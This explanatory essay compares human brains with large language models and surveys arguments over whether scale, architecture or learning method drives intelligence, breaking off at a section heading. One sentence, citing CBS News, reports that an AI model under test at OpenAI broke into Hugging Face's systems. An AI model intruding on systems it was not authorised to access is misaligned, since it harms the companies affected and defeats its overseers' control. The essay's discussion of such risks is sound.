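# Is intelligence a matter of scale, can AI surpass humans, and can we manage the risk if it does?

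## What is being compared: brains, models and the word "superhuman"

The human brain has the same general layout as the brains of other primates but is larger than any of them. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as ChatGPT became far more capable as their developers made them larger and trained them on more text. Some researchers infer that size explains most of the difference in ability in both cases, and that machines will surpass humans if they keep growing. Others give more weight to how a brain or program is organized, or to how it learns, and some doubt that "smarter than humans" has a definite meaning. Whether scale explains intelligence matters in practice because engineers and regulators developed their methods of managing risk for things like aircraft and power stations, which do not form plans of their own.

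Most of the argument concerns one family of AI, the large language model. Such a model is an artificial neural network, a very long series of multiplications and additions whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the network predicts each next token, and an algorithm shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of tokens, the developers stop changing the parameters, and the finished model answers questions by producing one token at a time. The network's rough counterparts in the brain are neurons, the cells that send signals to one another, and synapses, the junctions through which one neuron affects the next.

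### Scale, architecture and learning method

A capability gap is a difference in the range and difficulty of the tasks that two minds can do, whatever causes it. Suppose one restaurant kitchen makes forty different dishes on a busy night and its neighbour makes eight. The first kitchen may have twelve cooks and the second three. That would be a difference of scale, meaning how much of the same thing a system has: neurons and synapses in a brain; parameters, training data and computation in an AI model. Or both kitchens may have six cooks, but in one they pass half-finished plates between linked stations, while in the other each cook works alone. That would be a difference of architecture, the way the parts connect. Or the staff and layout may be the same, but one set of cooks memorised recipes from a book, while the other cooked, tasted what came back from the dining room and changed the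 seasoning. That would be a difference of learning method, the rule and the kind of experience by which a system improves.

The results alone don't show which explanation is right, and the causes can also combine, so one may have little effect without another. Isolating a cause requires changing one thing and keeping the rest the same. No one can do that with human evolution. AI developers can do it with models, though they seldom do so with their flagship products. For example, *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that differs from its predecessor in several ways at the same time. It has more active parameters, a new mechanism for handling long texts and a new algorithm for adjusting the parameters.

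An advantage of scale is that researchers can measure it. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, training data or computation. For Pythia, a family of small research models, *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) fits an error proportional to N^−0.1, where N is the number of parameters. Multiplying N by ten therefore cuts the predicted error by about a fifth, to 10^−0.1, or about 0.79, of what it was. This is the error in predicting text, and how it translates into ability is a separate question. On a test of grammatical judgement, where guessing scores about 0.5, the Pythia model with 160 million parameters scored 0.74 and the one with 410 million scored 0.81.

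People often confuse two kinds of computation. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to make a model, and inference compute is the number the finished model uses to work on a problem. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts training compute at around 10^26 operations for a recent leading model and inference compute at around 10^14 for a chatbot's reply. At those rates, a company would have to serve about a trillion replies before it had used as much computation on answering as on training.

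### The sizes side by side

The brain figures in the table below are order-of-magnitude estimates from *Hostages* (Mordecki, 2026), an essay by a mathematician in Uruguay on the future of his profession, except for the conversion of watts into energy over twenty years. Mordecki calls the comparison with machines crude. The machine figures are for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, because DeepSeek has published its size and training data, except for the energy figure, which is an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI for xAI's Grok 4.

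| | Human brain | Large AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | about 86 billion | developers seldom report a comparable count |
| Connections | 100 to 1,000 trillion synapses | 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active for any one token |
| Language | 0.1 to 1 billion words by adulthood | 33 trillion training tokens |
| Energy | 20 watts, or about 3.5 megawatt-hours in twenty years | about 310,000 megawatt-hours to train (Grok 4) |

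The best-known of these numbers, 86 billion neurons, comes from a 2009 study of four male brains. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, used the published mean and range to recover the four separate counts, which run from 79 to 95 billion, and calculated that so small a sample only places the average between 73 and 99 billion. A later count of five elderly women's brains, using the same technique, places it between 61 and 73 billion. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defends the familiar figure, although his own group made the later count. The uncertainty matters little here, since an error of a quarter is small compared with gaps of a hundredfold. It matters more which neurons are counted. According to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, only 16 billion of the 86 billion are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer on which language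 and reasoning largely depend. Most of the others are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the head best known for helping to coordinate movement.

The number of synapses is far more uncertain. In *On human nanoscale synaptome*, Nowinski (2024) found published figures ranging from 1,000 to 30,000 synapses per neuron. Each synapse joins two neurons, so he multiplies neurons by synapses per neuron and halves the result. With 86 billion neurons, that gives between 43 trillion and 1.3 quadrillion synapses, or 27 to 800 times the parameter count of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Even Kimi K3, the largest openly released model that *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) records as of late July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, well below the lowest synapse count.

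Models, however, are exposed to far more language than people are. Estimates of human exposure vary. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), the report on a contest to train models on child-sized amounts of text, cites 2 to 7 million words a year for children, while *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites 350 million words by college age. Assuming 1.3 tokens per word, DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on about 25 trillion words, roughly 70,000 times the college-age figure. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) converts training sets into years of listening at 30,000 words a day, counting each token as a word. By that measure, a person would need about three million years to hear all of DeepSeek's training data.

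Word counts leave out much of what a child receives. A child sees the dog while hearing the word for it, and gets an answer when she points. The kind of language children hear also matters, but it does not seem to fully explain the gap in data between children and models. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) compared how vocabulary grows with exposure and found that children learn more and more from each additional word they hear, while models gain at a constant proportional rate, even when trained on speech addressed to children. The paper offers this growing efficiency as a possible explanation for the gap, but such a comparison cannot confirm it.

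Training Grok 4 took nearly 90,000 times the energy a brain uses in twenty years, if Epoch AI's estimate is right. Epoch AI derived it from xAI's often vague public statements about its chips and regards it as quite uncertain. Other models need much less. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which covers a publicly documented Swiss project, reports roughly 5,000 megawatt-hours for the main training of the previous version. That figure counts only the processor modules, while Epoch AI's estimate also includes cooling and other equipment. Figures for the brain differ as well, and *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (2023) uses 12 watts. It remains unclear why the brain needs so little energy, as Wang (2026) observes in *How does the brain do more with less energy?*.

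The difference in energy use is much smaller once training is over. Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot uses 0.6 watt-hours to reply to a 100-word message, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. A 20-watt brain uses that much in under two minutes, so a person who spends ten minutes writing the same reply uses more energy than the chatbot. Long tasks take a model far more energy because it has to process much more text. The brain's energy advantage is mainly in acquiring its abilities, and even that comparison leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain before birth.

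### Why a parameter is only loosely like a synapse

Synapses and parameters both help to set how strongly one unit acts on another, and learning changes both. But developers decide a model's wiring in advance, and training alters only the strengths of the connections. In a brain, the connections themselves vary from person to person and change with experience, so part of what someone has learned may lie in which neurons are joined at all. Nowinski calculates that recording which neurons and which of their terminals meet would take 14 bytes per synapse, without recording the strength of the connection. By comparison, DeepSeek stores most of the parameters in DeepSeek-V4-Pro at four bits each, enough to distinguish sixteen values.

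A model also uses the same parameters for every token of a text, whereas a synapse handles only the signals that reach it. A trained model's parameters normally stay fixed during a conversation, while a person's synapses may change.

There is therefore no agreed way to convert synapses into parameters. A synapse might do the work of several parameters, because its chemistry and timing matter as well as its strength, or of less than one, because it is noisy. Anyone who argues that models must grow a hundredfold to match the brain is assuming that one synapse equals one parameter. They are also comparing a whole brain, most of which has little to do with language, with a program that does a much narrower range of things.

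### Narrow and general superhuman AI

Superhuman AI is AI that outperforms the best humans. Narrow superhuman AI does so in a single field, and has existed for decades. In May 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. The program AlphaGo had similar success at the board game Go in 2015 and 2016. Mordecki remarks that after Deep Blue's win, chess lost its aura as one of the most important intellectual activities and became a game, though a deep one. One can see this as moving the goalposts, or as a discovery that a machine can play chess superbly without being able to do anything else.

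General superhuman AI would outperform the best humans in nearly all cognitive fields. The idea depends on general intelligence, the ability to learn and do many different tasks, including new ones, and it is disputed whether even humans have that in a strict sense. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* describes the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that some tasks people find hard, such as chess, are easy for AI, while many that people find easy are very hard for it. An AI system may therefore outperform the best human in one field and do worse than an ordinary person in another, so AI may not overtake humans in every field at once.

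The stronger terms have a longer history. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever" (quoted in CBS News, 2026, *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*). Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, defined superintelligence in *Superintelligence* (2014) as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit petitioning to halt the development of superintelligence, speaks of AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

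These definitions agree on breadth and on a wide margin, but they are less clear about whom the machine has to beat. Good compares the machine with one person, the cleverest there is. When CBS News asked Max Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for an example, he imagined AI smarter than all eight billion people together. These comparisons are very different, because most of what humans have achieved took many people working together over generations. A machine could outdo every individual scientist and still fall short of what scientists achieve together. It would be ultraintelligent by Good's standard but would not match Tegmark's example.

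### Three separate questions

The dispute involves three questions: what causes capability gaps, whether machines can surpass humans in general, and what would follow for people and risk management if they did. The third question covers tools that safety engineers already use. Probabilistic risk assessment breaks a possible accident into component failures and combines their probabilities. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

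Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Someone may think that scale explains the gap between chimpanzees and humans but doubt that there is enough energy for machines to surpass us. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* treats superintelligence as possible in principle but out of reach on present-day chips, because the computations would need far more energy than civilisation can supply. Someone who thinks scale is insufficient may still expect superhuman AI to come from an architecture or a learning method that nobody has found yet.

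Surpassing humans at a task does not by itself make a system dangerous. Deep Blue outplayed every human at chess, and no one needed a new theory of safety to operate it. A system can also cause harm without being superintelligent. CBS News reports that in 2026 an AI model being tested at OpenAI broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. In the same report, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says that present systems are nowhere near the general capabilities of humans, but she worries that companies do not train them towards goals that would benefit humanity.

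The answer to each question affects how likely the answers to the others are. If intelligence comes mainly from scale, outsiders can get some warning of more capable AI by watching budgets and data centres. If it depends on a missing idea, the wait may be long and the advance may then come with very little notice.

Three views recur in the debate. The first is that intelligence, in both brains and machines, comes mostly from more parameters, data and computation, and that continued growth will carry AI past humans. The second is that the learner's design matters more than its size. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*, for example, traces capability to the structure of a model's access to information. The third is that "smarter than humans" describes something either impossible or too unclear to forecast, because intelligence is not a single quantity that a machine could have more of.

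## The first view: scale does most of the work

People who hold the first view argue from two histories, each of which makes the other look less like a coincidence: how the brain grew in human ancestors, and what happened in AI when researchers used more computation instead of building in expert knowledge.

### The argument from evolution

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term effects of AI, gave one of the fullest versions of the evolutionary argument in June 2023 on the Dwarkesh Podcast, an interview programme hosted by Dwarkesh Patel. *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), an introduction for lay readers, has a shorter one. Written out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

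1. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees parted only some millions of years ago.
2. The main change in the human line since then was a brain about three times larger.
3. Evolution had little time in which to produce a new design.
4. So more of the same produced a difference in kind, including language, science and technology.
5. Skulls, birth and diet do not limit machines.
6. So machines can go further than humans did.

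Shulman says one can "explain a lot of what is different about us with a brute force story". Human brains are larger and use more energy than chimpanzee brains, and human childhoods are longer. He compares this to training a bigger model for longer.

Shulman argues that other animals did not evolve large brains, useful as they are, because they could not sustain them. Suppose a small mammal has a 50 percent chance of dying in any three months. A childhood of thirty months spans ten such periods, so its chance of surviving to the end is 1 in 1,024. Food is another constraint. According to *Neurons all the way down* (2018), which summarises the work of the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, apes have smaller brains than the trend among primates would suggest because their diet does not supply enough calories. Humans found a way of life in which the benefits of a big brain outweighed its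 demands. They could learn from one another through language, fire made their food easier to digest, and they lived long enough to use what they learned.

The human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy, and the birth canal limits how large a baby's head can be. Training a network for ten times as long costs roughly ten times as much, but it doesn't carry the risk from predators that an animal faces while it learns. Data centres face shortages of power, chips and money, but more investment can ease them.

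### From mouse to human

A wider comparison gives some support to the third step, that there was little new design. In *The Convergence of AI code and Cortical Functioning*, Mumford (2020) observes that most organisations need radical changes when they grow by a large factor, but the cerebral cortex apparently did not. It grows more than a thousandfold, from about 13 million neurons in a mouse to 16 billion in a human, and keeps the same six layers, main type of cell and basic areas. Mumford, an emeritus mathematician at Brown University, concludes that "whatever algorithm makes mice smart seems to be the same thing" that works in people.

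He sees a similar resilience in AI. In his lectures, he trains a network with 12 parameters to tell points inside a circle from points outside it. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, and its developers trained it by adjusting them step by step in essentially the same way.

Mumford does not think size is enough, though. He expects general AI to need something like memory, feedback from higher to lower levels, and more separate modules. His comparison also covers only the cortex. *Superintelligence FAQ* counts "major redesigns in several brain structures" between the first rat-like creatures and chimpanzees, followed by very minor changes between chimpanzees and humans. Both accounts may be right, since the cortex could have kept its plan while other parts changed, but then people would differ from mice in more than the size of the cortex.

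### The engineers' version

The best-known text on the engineering side is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Rich Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). Sutton draws on seventy years of AI research to argue that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In chess, many researchers had tried to encode human understanding of the game, but Deep Blue won by massive search. Much the same happened in Go about twenty years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods won a competition in the 1970s against systems with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. Each time, human knowledge helped in the short run but later slowed progress, because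 computation kept getting cheaper.

Sutton recommends search and learning, the two methods he thinks can keep improving as computation grows. This is a narrower claim than "bigger is better", because extra computation helps only methods that can use it, and someone still has to find those methods.

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, went further in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), written just after the release of GPT-3. GPT-3 was 117 times larger than GPT-2 and could pick up a new task from a few examples in the user's message, though nobody had designed it to. Gwern took this as support for a "strong" scaling hypothesis. This hypothesis holds that once researchers have an architecture that can grow, more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as they train larger versions on more varied data. On this view, powerful networks are "just" weak ones scaled up, much as human brains look like scaled-up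 primate brains. He attributed a weaker hypothesis to the company DeepMind, that researchers must still invent the parts of a mind one at a time, although they can then scale up each part.

Gwern argues that predicting text should lead to intelligence because simple patterns improve predictions only so far. A program that guesses at random needs 8 bits of information, or eight yes-or-no answers, to settle each character. Knowing how common each letter is cuts this to about 5 bits, and knowing which words tend to appear together cuts it to less than 3. After that the gains are tiny. A model that always writes "she" for a character called Janelle saves less than 0.02 bits per character compared with one that guesses between "he" and "she". People need about 0.7 bits per character. To close the remaining gap, Gwern argues, a model has to get hard things right, such as who in a story is still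 alive and what happens to ice cream in a freezer. A small network can get by on memorised fragments, but with enough data, memorising every sum takes up more room than a general rule for addition, and training then favours the rule.

Gwern admits that this argument alone never convinced him. A perfect predictor would have to understand what it predicts, but building one might take more text than exists or an impossibly large network. He changed his mind because GPT-3 kept improving where he had expected the gains to fade. *larger language models may disappoint you* objects that the enthusiasts' case at the time rested only on the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Developers have made many larger models since, but they usually changed other things too.

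### The view in 2026

The most prominent person who still holds this view is Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he told Patel that he had not changed his mind since 2017, when he wrote "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He argued there that clever techniques matter little, and listed seven things that do matter: the amount of computation, the amount of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, a training goal that can keep driving improvement, and two items that keep the arithmetic stable. He says that reinforcement learning now brings the same steady gains as text prediction did. On mathematics contests, for example, a model's score rises by about the same amount each time training time is multiplied by the same factor. He puts the chance of "a country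 of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90 percent.

Amodei is less sure of the exact date. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic plans to spend more cautiously than the biggest AI investors because he thinks even a slight miscalculation could ruin the company.

Only three of Amodei's seven items are scale in the strict sense: computation, amount of data and length of training. The breadth of the data and the training goal belong to learning method. In Amodei's own example, GPT-1 learned from a narrow body of fiction, and getting better at fiction did not help it much with other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a wide sample of the web and began to generalise. Amodei credits the breadth of the data, but GPT-2 was also larger, so the example does not separate the two causes.

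Patel raised an objection that he attributed, with some hesitation, to Sutton, who is sceptical of language models. Anything that learned as people do would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and specially built practice environments to learn to use a spreadsheet, so the industry may be scaling the wrong thing. Amodei replied that there is "a genuine puzzle here, but it may not matter". A model starts from random numbers, while a baby's brain already has regions connected to its senses and muscles, so he places training somewhere between human evolution and human learning. This would help explain why models need so much more text than children do. The design that brains start with, and that language models lack, may also be part of the reason brains gained so much from growing larger.

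Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist until 2024, was an early believer in scale but now expects research to drive progress instead. He described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and said that another age of research would begin in 2026, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). He still aims to build machines that surpass people, since the company he founded after leaving OpenAI is called Safe Superintelligence.

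### How far is it from an ordinary person to Einstein?

People who hold the scale view often expect machines to pass quickly through the human range of intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that superhuman AI could destroy humanity, argued in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) that the distance from the village idiot to Einstein is tiny compared with the distance from a chimpanzee to any human, though it looks enormous in everyday life. Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts and differ, if at all, by minor genetic adjustments. A chimpanzee could not tell which of them was the genius. Yudkowsky's diagram places the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein near the left end of a line of increasing intelligence that continues far to the right.

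*Superintelligence FAQ* uses invented scores to show how the gap between average and exceptional people affects the time AI would take to cross it. Suppose AI gains two points a year. If an average person scores 100 and Einstein 200, AI takes fifty years to get from one level to the other. If they score 98 and 100, it takes one year, and people have almost no time to get used to machines of ordinary human ability before extraordinary ones arrive.

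When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram in 2006, he told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be "way off on the right". They may have been measuring different things, since Yudkowsky means distance "in the space of brain designs", while Einstein and an average person are very far apart in what they can do in physics. We can't infer from either distance how long AI developers will take to cover it. Looking back over three years, Amodei described models that went from the level of a smart high-school student to that of a smart college student, and then to the beginnings of doctoral and professional work. That progress was slower than the one-year climb in the FAQ's second example, but its timescale is much closer to one year than to fifty.

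Yudkowsky's scale measures design, so it does not support the idea that size is what counts. In the same essay he complains that evolution produced a poorly designed brain, and that a person needs trillions of synapses and full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. If he is right, a better-designed AI could surpass people without being larger than a human brain. His fear of superhuman AI therefore does not depend on the scale view.

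### Which steps hold

The first step is factual, as is the tripling of the brain in the second. *Superintelligence FAQ* puts the split from chimpanzees at about five million years ago. Many estimates are somewhat higher, but this makes little difference. More seriously, it wrongly says that only a few hundred thousand years have passed since the australopithecines, small-brained relatives of early humans. The real figure is around two million, which leaves more time for changes in design. Calling size the "main" change is a judgement. Shulman himself also mentions a longer childhood, more play and a stronger urge to copy others.

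The third step is inferred from how little time evolution had. A few million years may be too short to develop a complicated new organ, but small changes can have large effects, and neuron counts would not reveal a difference in fine wiring. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone suggested on the Dwarkesh Podcast that evolution may have built much of the brain's complexity into its loss functions, the measures of error that learning reduces. Different brain areas may have different loss functions, which switch on at different ages. A few changes to these functions could alter what a brain learns while leaving its anatomy almost the same.

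Culture complicates the fourth step. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that humans succeeded through cultural evolution rather than raw intelligence. *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution* points out that marooned European explorers regularly starved in places where foragers had thrived for thousands of years. The explorers had human brains too, but they lacked the local knowledge. Shulman accepts much of this, and thinks that larger brains and accumulated knowledge each made the other more valuable. That is plausible, but we still don't know how much brain size contributed on its own.

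Shulman's figures for living people suggest that this contribution may be modest. The correlation between brain size and cognitive ability is only 0.25 to 0.3. From this, he estimates that doubling the size of a human brain would raise ability by two standard deviations, enough to move an average person into the top 2 or 3 percent. That would be a large gain, but much smaller than the gap between a chimpanzee and a person. The estimate is only weak evidence, because it applies the correlation far beyond the range in which anyone has measured it.

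The fifth step is true, but removing an obstacle to growth does not guarantee that growth will help. Even if all five steps were true, they would show only that enlarging a primate brain once produced a great gain, in a social animal with hands and a long childhood. The sixth step applies that result to machines with a different architecture and learning method. Even among mammals, the benefit of a larger brain varies. Primates pack more neurons into a given brain volume than other mammals, especially in the cortex, so they gain more neurons from the same growth in volume.

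The evidence from evolution can therefore make large gains from scale in AI more plausible, but only testing AI systems can show whether they occur. Shulman argued in 2023 that companies can increase their spending on training very quickly for a while by redirecting money, chips and researchers from other uses, but that they can do this only once. If capabilities still fall short at that limit, further increases will have to wait for the slow growth of the economy. So he thought advanced AI was more likely to arrive in the following ten years than in any later decade of the century.

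## The second view: the design of the learner matters more

Once companies can no longer increase their spending on computation quickly, progress will depend more on how they use the computation they have. People who hold the second view think it already does. They believe present systems lack something that making them larger will not provide, though they disagree about what it is. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews the dispute over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. It separates whether scaling will keep bringing gains from whether those gains will lead to general intelligence. Both sides expect scores on standard tests to rise, so they differ mainly over whether the improvement will carry over to tasks unlike those in training.

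Someone can hold this view and still expect AI to surpass people. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, ruled out reaching human-level AI by "just scaling up" large language models when he was chief AI scientist at Meta (Fortune, 2025). But in *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. He thinks this will take a few conceptual breakthroughs first.

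### Predicting the gist instead of the details

LeCun wants AI to have a world model, which predicts the state of the world after a given action. People use something like this when they work out how to turn a sofa through a doorway before they lift it.

He thinks the method that works for text cannot teach this well. A language has a finite number of words, so a model can give each possible next word a probability. Nobody can list every possible next frame of a video, and many of the details, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree, cannot be predicted from earlier frames at all. LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which works as follows:

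1. A neural network called an encoder turns the visible part of a video into a list of numbers, called a representation.
2. An encoder does the same for a part that the system cannot see, such as the next few seconds.
3. Another network, the predictor, estimates the second list from the first.
4. Training adjusts the networks to bring the estimate closer to the actual list. The system never has to reproduce a pixel, so the encoders can drop details that nobody could predict.
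5. The encoders could make prediction perfect, and useless, by giving every video the same list. Researchers call this collapse. To prevent it, they add a rule that makes the lists keep as much information as possible.
6. For planning, the predictor also receives a possible action and estimates the representation that would follow. The system tries many sequences of actions in this way and chooses the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal.

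LeCun compares this to the gas laws, which predict the pressure of a gas while ignoring the position of every molecule.

A robot running V-JEPA 2, Meta's video version of JEPA, moved unfamiliar objects on command, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI publication Transformer. Meta reported in 2025 that it had trained the model on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings. Sixty-two hours is impressively little, but a million hours is more than a century of continuous viewing, about sixty times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, so JEPA has not yet shown that it can learn from as little data as a child does.

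LeCun also objects that a pure language model does not search for an answer by comparing possible solutions. He acknowledges that newer systems generate many answers and select the best, but he calls this a very primitive kind of search and thinks search should operate on representations rather than words. Language models may be closer to the design he prefers than he suggests. Transformer points out that they have had to build complex internal representations to predict text as well as they do. We cannot infer from the difficulty of predicting video whether those representations are good enough for planning.

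His remaining complaint is about experts who write example answers for further training. These experts can cover common questions, but uncommon ones are endless, and a system that seemed brilliant may suddenly fail on them. Researchers can check this claim against each new generation of models.

### Learning from experience

Rich Sutton wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, but he thinks language models are learning from the wrong source. He sees human writing as another store of human knowledge that will run out. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, argue that a system trained on human thought inherits its limits. A system trained on the reasoning of 5,000 years ago, for example, might have explained physical events by the spirits in things.

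Silver and Sutton propose agents that act over months or years, observe what happens and take their reward from the results. A fitness assistant, for example, could learn from its user's heart rate, sleep and step count, rather than from a person's judgment of whether its advice sounds sensible. They also cite AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's mathematics system, which started with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more, using a program that checks whether each step is valid.

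The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, similarly argues that passive learning from text or video typically yields correlations, while an agent that acts, such as a robot, can test what causes what (AAAI, 2025). LeCun gives the example of eight-month-old babies who drop toy after toy from a high chair to see whether everything falls. A helium balloon fascinates them because it breaks the rule they have just learned.

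Mathematics and board games suit this method unusually well because a computer can run millions of trials and immediately check which succeeded. By contrast, a company that enters a new market may wait a year for a single result. A world model could help by letting an agent try out actions in simulation first, which is why LeCun's proposal and Sutton's complement each other. Transformer reports that such simulation currently works only for fairly short, specific tasks.

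Language model developers already use reinforcement learning. Dario Amodei counts it as one more thing to scale, although it changes the learning method. The remaining disagreement is over whether it is enough to take a model trained on most of the internet and have it practice in environments that people have built.

### Learning on the job

An employee who learns that a supplier closes early on Fridays still remembers it months later, but a language model with fixed parameters does not retain it unless software saves a note for the model to read. Such notes work well for facts but less well for skills, just as a person can't learn to play the violin by reading a page of instructions.

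Developers could keep training a model on what it encounters in use. But the same parameters serve every task, so a change that improves one answer may spoil many others. Researchers can reduce this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, by mixing old examples with the new ones or by changing only a few parameters. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that in 2025 the AAAI panel still named continuous learning as a fundamental gap, along with long-term planning and memory for particular events.

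Ilya Sutskever puts this kind of learning at the centre of his plans. In his November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he compared today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins every contest. He expects a second student, who practises for only 100 hours and also does well, to have the better career, because that student's talent carries over to other work. Sutskever wants to build something like a gifted fifteen-year-old, who knows little at first but can learn any job. If copies of such a system learned different jobs and pooled what they knew, together they would know more than any human.

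This is why Sutskever thinks the age of scaling has given way to a new age of research, "just with big computers", as Transformer quotes him. He dates the previous age of research from 2012 to 2020, but the boundaries are rough. AlexNet, the image-recognition network he helped create in 2012, itself showed what more data and computation could do.

A Stanford panel of twelve experts reached a similar judgement in November 2026. According to *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026), the panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years but finds that new, high-quality data is running short and that computation for the leading models costs too much. The panel expects further progress to come from better algorithms, smaller models and letting models reason for longer. Longer reasoning uses more inference compute, which is also a form of scale.

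### Intelligence as efficiency

François Chollet, a software engineer and co-founder of the ARC Prize for AI research, thinks the field has been measuring the wrong thing. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. Much simplified, his formula is:

intelligence = average over many tasks of (skill reached × how new the task's demands are) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

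Suppose two people learn an unfamiliar card game until they win 60 percent of the time. One needs 20 games and the other 20,000. They are equally skilled, but if they started with the same small amount of relevant knowledge, the first learned close to a thousand times more efficiently. Or suppose a developer gives a model ten times as much practice and its skill doubles. The model is more useful, but by this measure it learned about a fifth as efficiently. Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to test this efficiency by requiring the solver to work out their rules from very little information.

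His definition makes skill a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can increase a system's skill by training it on more data. The definition is less clearly an argument against larger networks, because the formula does not include the number of parameters, and a larger network that learned more from the same examples would count as more intelligent.

Chollet's definition also does not rule out superhuman AI through scale. A system that had practised everything could outperform the best humans in nearly all fields and still be a slow learner. His case depends on the further claim that important tasks keep arising for which nobody has training data. That seems true of scientific research and of running a business, though new tasks there usually resemble old ones in part.

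Chollet has claimed that OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). He argued that leading laboratories stopped publishing their research and that language models drew attention away from other ideas. No one can test this claim, because we can't observe how research would have progressed without ChatGPT.

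### A hundred million words against ten trillion tokens

By adulthood, a person has encountered roughly a hundred million to a billion words. A training set of ten trillion tokens, less than a third of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's total, contains between 7,700 and 77,000 times as many words.

One reply is that words are a small part of what people take in. LeCun has often calculated in his talks that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, with the optic nerves carrying perhaps two million bytes a second, which comes to about 10^14 bytes. A model trained on ten trillion tokens of text, at three or four bytes each, has received less than half as much. Much of the visual data is repetitive, though, since one second of a living room looks much like the next. People blind from birth also learn to speak and reason without it, so the number of bytes from the eyes cannot be the main explanation.

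Self-driving cars show that rich sensory data does not close the gap by itself. Transformer notes that Florida requires 50 supervised hours before a teenager can get a driving licence, while Waymo's system has covered more than 200 million miles. At an average of 30 miles an hour, the teenager would have driven 1,500 miles, less than a hundred-thousandth of Waymo's total. This comparison overstates the gap, because the teenager has already spent years learning how objects and people move, and Waymo drives many of its miles to carry passengers rather than because its system still needs the practice.

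Another reply is that evolution did most of a child's learning in advance. Amodei makes this argument when he places training somewhere between evolution and a human lifetime. But the human genome's roughly three billion letters fit into 750 megabytes, about a thousandth of the space DeepSeek-V4-Pro's parameters take up. The genome is therefore too small to hold anything like the detail stored in a trained model, though it could hold a layout for the brain and rules for learning, which is close to what proponents of the second view say machines lack.

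Design can substitute for data in some cases. *The Giant Hippocampus* (Seol, 2026) gives the example of convolutional networks, whose design assumes that nearby parts of an image belong together. They learned to recognise images from far fewer examples than later, more general designs needed. Seol, an independent researcher, argues that the brain does the same, with differently structured areas for different problems, while AI companies use one design for everything. This is compatible with David Mumford's observation that the cortex has the same six layers in mice and humans, because the thickness and make-up of those layers vary from area to area. But the more general designs caught up in image recognition once they had enough data, as *The Bitter Lesson* would predict. If the Stanford panel is right that good data is running short, built-in structure should be more useful now than it was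 then.

None of these comparisons accounts for how much a model learns. Its ten trillion tokens cover law, medicine, programming and dozens of languages, far more than any one person studies. This breadth therefore explains some of the gap in data, although nobody has a good way to measure how much.

### What researchers think

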